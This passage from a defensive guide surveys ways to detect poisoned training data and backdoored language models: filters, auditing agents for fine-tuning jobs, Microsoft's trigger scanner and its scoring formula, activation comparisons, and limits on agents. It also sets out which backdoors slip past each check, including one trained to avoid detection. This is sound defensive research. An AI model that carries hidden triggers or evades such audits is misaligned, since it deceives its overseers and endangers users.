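Real filters vary widely in how much poison they catch. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for data that combines images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average and also threw away 5.4% of the clean data. Three competing filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9% of the poison. At TraceGuard's rates, filtering a corpus of a billion documents, 25,000 of them poisoned, would leave 400 poisoned documents and discard about 54 million clean ones.

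Poison in plain text may be harder to recognise. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical notes, and those with the file path contained no strange string that a filter could find. Zhang and colleagues expected false claims about products to get past most filters.

### Auditing a fine-tuning job

A fine-tuning dataset is small enough to inspect more closely, but filters can fail here too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested four filters on crowdsourced data that was about 2% poison. Three flagged unusual examples, and the fourth was a language model that rated each example's quality. Most configurations found none of the poison, and the best found 40% of it. The poisoned examples were relevant, well written and free of harmful content.

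A fine-tuning service can examine more than the training data, because it also has the model from before and after training. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave the dataset and both models to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read individual examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, ask both models the same question and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark to test a suspicion, for instance by adding a phrase from the training data to every request. At the end of each audit, it rated the risk from 0 to 10.

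In tests, the agent audited 13 fine-tuned GPT models 20 times each. Five were harmless, and the other eight came from known attacks, including a backdoor, training in secret codes, and a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were malicious. OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged nothing in most of the malicious datasets.

With all its tools, the agent detected the attack in 56.2% of audits of malicious models, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows how much the detection rate depended on what the agent could see.

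| What the agent could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Questioning the model was almost useless when the agent could not see the training data, because it did not know what to ask. When it could read the data, it could guess the trigger or work out the code, then test its guess on the model. A buyer who can only chat with a model is in much the same position as the agent without the data.

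The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless models, so a rate of 1% means one audit. They also picked some difficult harmless datasets, such as insecure code for teaching and text in Kashmiri, so ordinary fine-tuning jobs might cause fewer false alarms. Some high scores for harmless models had a real basis, since even innocent fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

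False alarms would outnumber real detections if attacks were rare. Suppose a service runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 of them are malicious. At these rates, the agent would flag about 56 malicious jobs and 999 harmless ones, so only one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. The service should therefore investigate flagged jobs before refusing them.

Repeating the audit catches more attacks. In another test, a second agent read the reports of ten audits and then ran its own investigation. Using only the training data and questions to the models, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten audits would still be fairly cheap.

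The results may overstate how easy backdoors are to detect. The backdoored model received some of the highest risk scores, but Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included descriptions of this kind of attack. The trigger was also well known from earlier research, and an unfamiliar one might be harder to spot.

A developer can use the same kind of agent to check a contractor's work, but the developer's datasets may be much larger than those in the experiment. The dataset with 1% malicious examples had only about 1,000 examples, and the agent needed the summaries to find the malicious ones. The experiment did not test whether the agent could find 90 malicious examples among hundreds of thousands.

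### Microsoft's scanner for finished models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually cannot read its training data. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers' backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.
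2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in the output, since the trigger may be among them.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and tests on more prompts whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

In the third step, the scanner gives each fragment a score. For backdoors that always produce the same answer, the formula is essentially:

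score = 0.2A + 0.6E + 0.2D

- A is the attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the fragment, meaning how much the fragment affects the model's processing of the other words. It is low for a trigger, which a backdoored model processes almost separately.
- E is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its unpredictability. It is low if the fragment makes the model give one fixed answer.
- D is based on the logarithm of the probability of the model's normal answer. It is low if the fragment makes that answer unlikely.

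A real trigger should therefore have a low score. The full formula adds penalties for fragments that only make the model stop or repeat one token. For backdoors that produce insecure code, where the answers vary more, the researchers gave A a weight of 0.6 and E a weight of 0.2.

The scanner was tested on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When triggered, 41 of the poisoned models produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these models. The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of the clean models, but because there were only 13, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

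The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate the planted behaviour. Inexact triggers may work less well on backdoors from pretraining, because further clean pretraining can stop phrases similar to the trigger from working.

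The scanner also relies on the model having memorised its poison, and the test models had a lot to memorise because half of their training examples were poisoned. For the hostile sentence, that meant about 1,300 examples, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German from fewer than 100. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) backdoored a model by putting the trigger in about 5% of its training examples, then looked for memorised poison and found only weak signs of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor in fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether the scanner would find one planted in pretraining.

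The last step needs a separate test for each kind of misbehaviour. The researchers used two, one for answers that become alike and one for insecure code. A model that switches to German would probably pass both, because it would still give different answers to different questions. A language check would be easy to add, but testers would first have to anticipate that kind of misbehaviour.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It cannot examine closed models, and it works best on backdoors with a fixed answer. Microsoft also points out that a model file can contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads the file. Malware scanners can look for such malware, but they don't detect behaviour the model has learned.

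### Comparing a model with an original

A matching hash shows that a copy of an open-weight model is identical to the official release, but not whether the release itself was poisoned.

If the hashes differ, an investigator who has both files can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what changed. This could expose an attack like the one in which Claude agents directly edited a tiny fraction of the weights, because ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to change so few. But full fine-tuning, or compressing a model to run on a smaller computer, can change nearly every weight. The investigator then can't tell from the differences whether the change was malicious.

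A model poisoned in pretraining has no clean original to compare it with. The official release is poisoned, so a copy's hash will match the official one. The developer may have saved earlier versions, but if the poison was spread throughout the data, a version saved before the model was trained on most of it will also have learned much less of everything else. Any difference between the two versions could be the result of more training.

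Haselhorst and colleagues developed a partial substitute. They take a public model they assume is clean, possibly from a different developer, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and look for the subjects on which the models' internal activity differs most.

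In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of prompts, and the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter showed the largest difference, so an investigator who didn't know about the backdoor would have known to examine prompts about Harry Potter. When the researchers trained the suspect model to avoid detection, the backdoor worked in at most 48% of tests with the trigger, down from 100%, though they tried this with only one backdoor.

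The method works much less well if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no related subject leads to it. The signal was also weak for political censorship in models from Qwen and DeepSeek. The researchers say the comparison cannot show whether anyone planted a behaviour on purpose. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Comparing a model with a reference model may not reveal a backdoor planted through web pages. Developers often train on the same web crawl, so both models may have learned the backdoor from the same poisoned pages.

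### Limiting what a deployed agent can do

Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control an agent's actions. Their backdoored agent had to download a program from the attacker's address and run it. An organisation could block this without knowing the trigger by letting the agent contact only approved addresses. It could also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a malicious program can do little damage.

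Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. This would help against the backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, which sent a user's login details to the attacker. An agent that never receives those details cannot send them. If its task requires them, using login details that work on only one system limits the harm from a leak.

A person can also review risky commands before they run, but may not recognise a harmful one, especially in a set-up task that normally involves downloading programs. Someone who approves dozens of such commands a day could easily approve a harmful one too. Automatic classifiers can also screen commands, but they will make mistakes as well.

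These limits do not stop a model from giving a false answer about a product or from writing insecure code, since writing code is a normal action for a coding agent. People still have to review the code and check important claims.

Another option is to watch the model's internal activity while it works and stop it when something unusual happens. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several detectors of this kind. A detector's score is how often it rates a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. Most scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. Detectors based directly on internal activity did worse on a trigger that depended on context, while the paper's own method remained almost perfect.

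*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, and a defender who doesn't would find it much harder to identify the right features.

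### Which check suits which attack

The choice of check depends on how the poison got in and on what the defender can see.

| Attack | Most useful checks | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider plants web pages before pretraining | Provenance, filtering, limits on agents | A few hundred documents for a simple backdoor; false claims in ordinary prose |
| Contractor adds examples to a developer's dataset | Audits that use both the data and the models | A small number of harmless-looking examples in a very large dataset |
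| Customer misuses a fine-tuning service | Repeated audits before the model goes into use | About half of the attacks in Egler and colleagues' tests |
| Stranger republishes an altered model | Hash, comparison of weights, Microsoft's scanner | A backdoor with varied answers, in a copy that people chose knowing it had changed |
| Insider replaces the model in use | Hash of the running model, compared with the approved version | A backdoor added before the company approved the model |

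A buyer's simplest protection is to download the official release and check its hash. A buyer who needs a modified copy can scan the file for malware, run Microsoft's scanner and compare the copy with the original on the buyer's own tasks. An agent needs restricted access even if it passes every check, because none of them rules out a backdoor planted during pretraining.

A fine-tuning service is best placed to detect an attack because it has the training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning. It can audit every job cheaply, repeat the audit for suspicious jobs and have a person examine those that still look dangerous. It can also delay access to the new model until the audit is finished.

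A developer can record the source of every document, filter the data and keep intermediate versions of the model. If someone later reports a trigger, the developer can search the corpus for it and find out when the behaviour first appeared. The developer can also test its own checks with harmless backdoors, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a benchmark for detection methods. For example, it could train a test model to switch to German after a secret phrase and ask its auditors to find the backdoor without hints. If they find only one in five such backdoors, their failure to find one in the real model is weak evidence that it has none.
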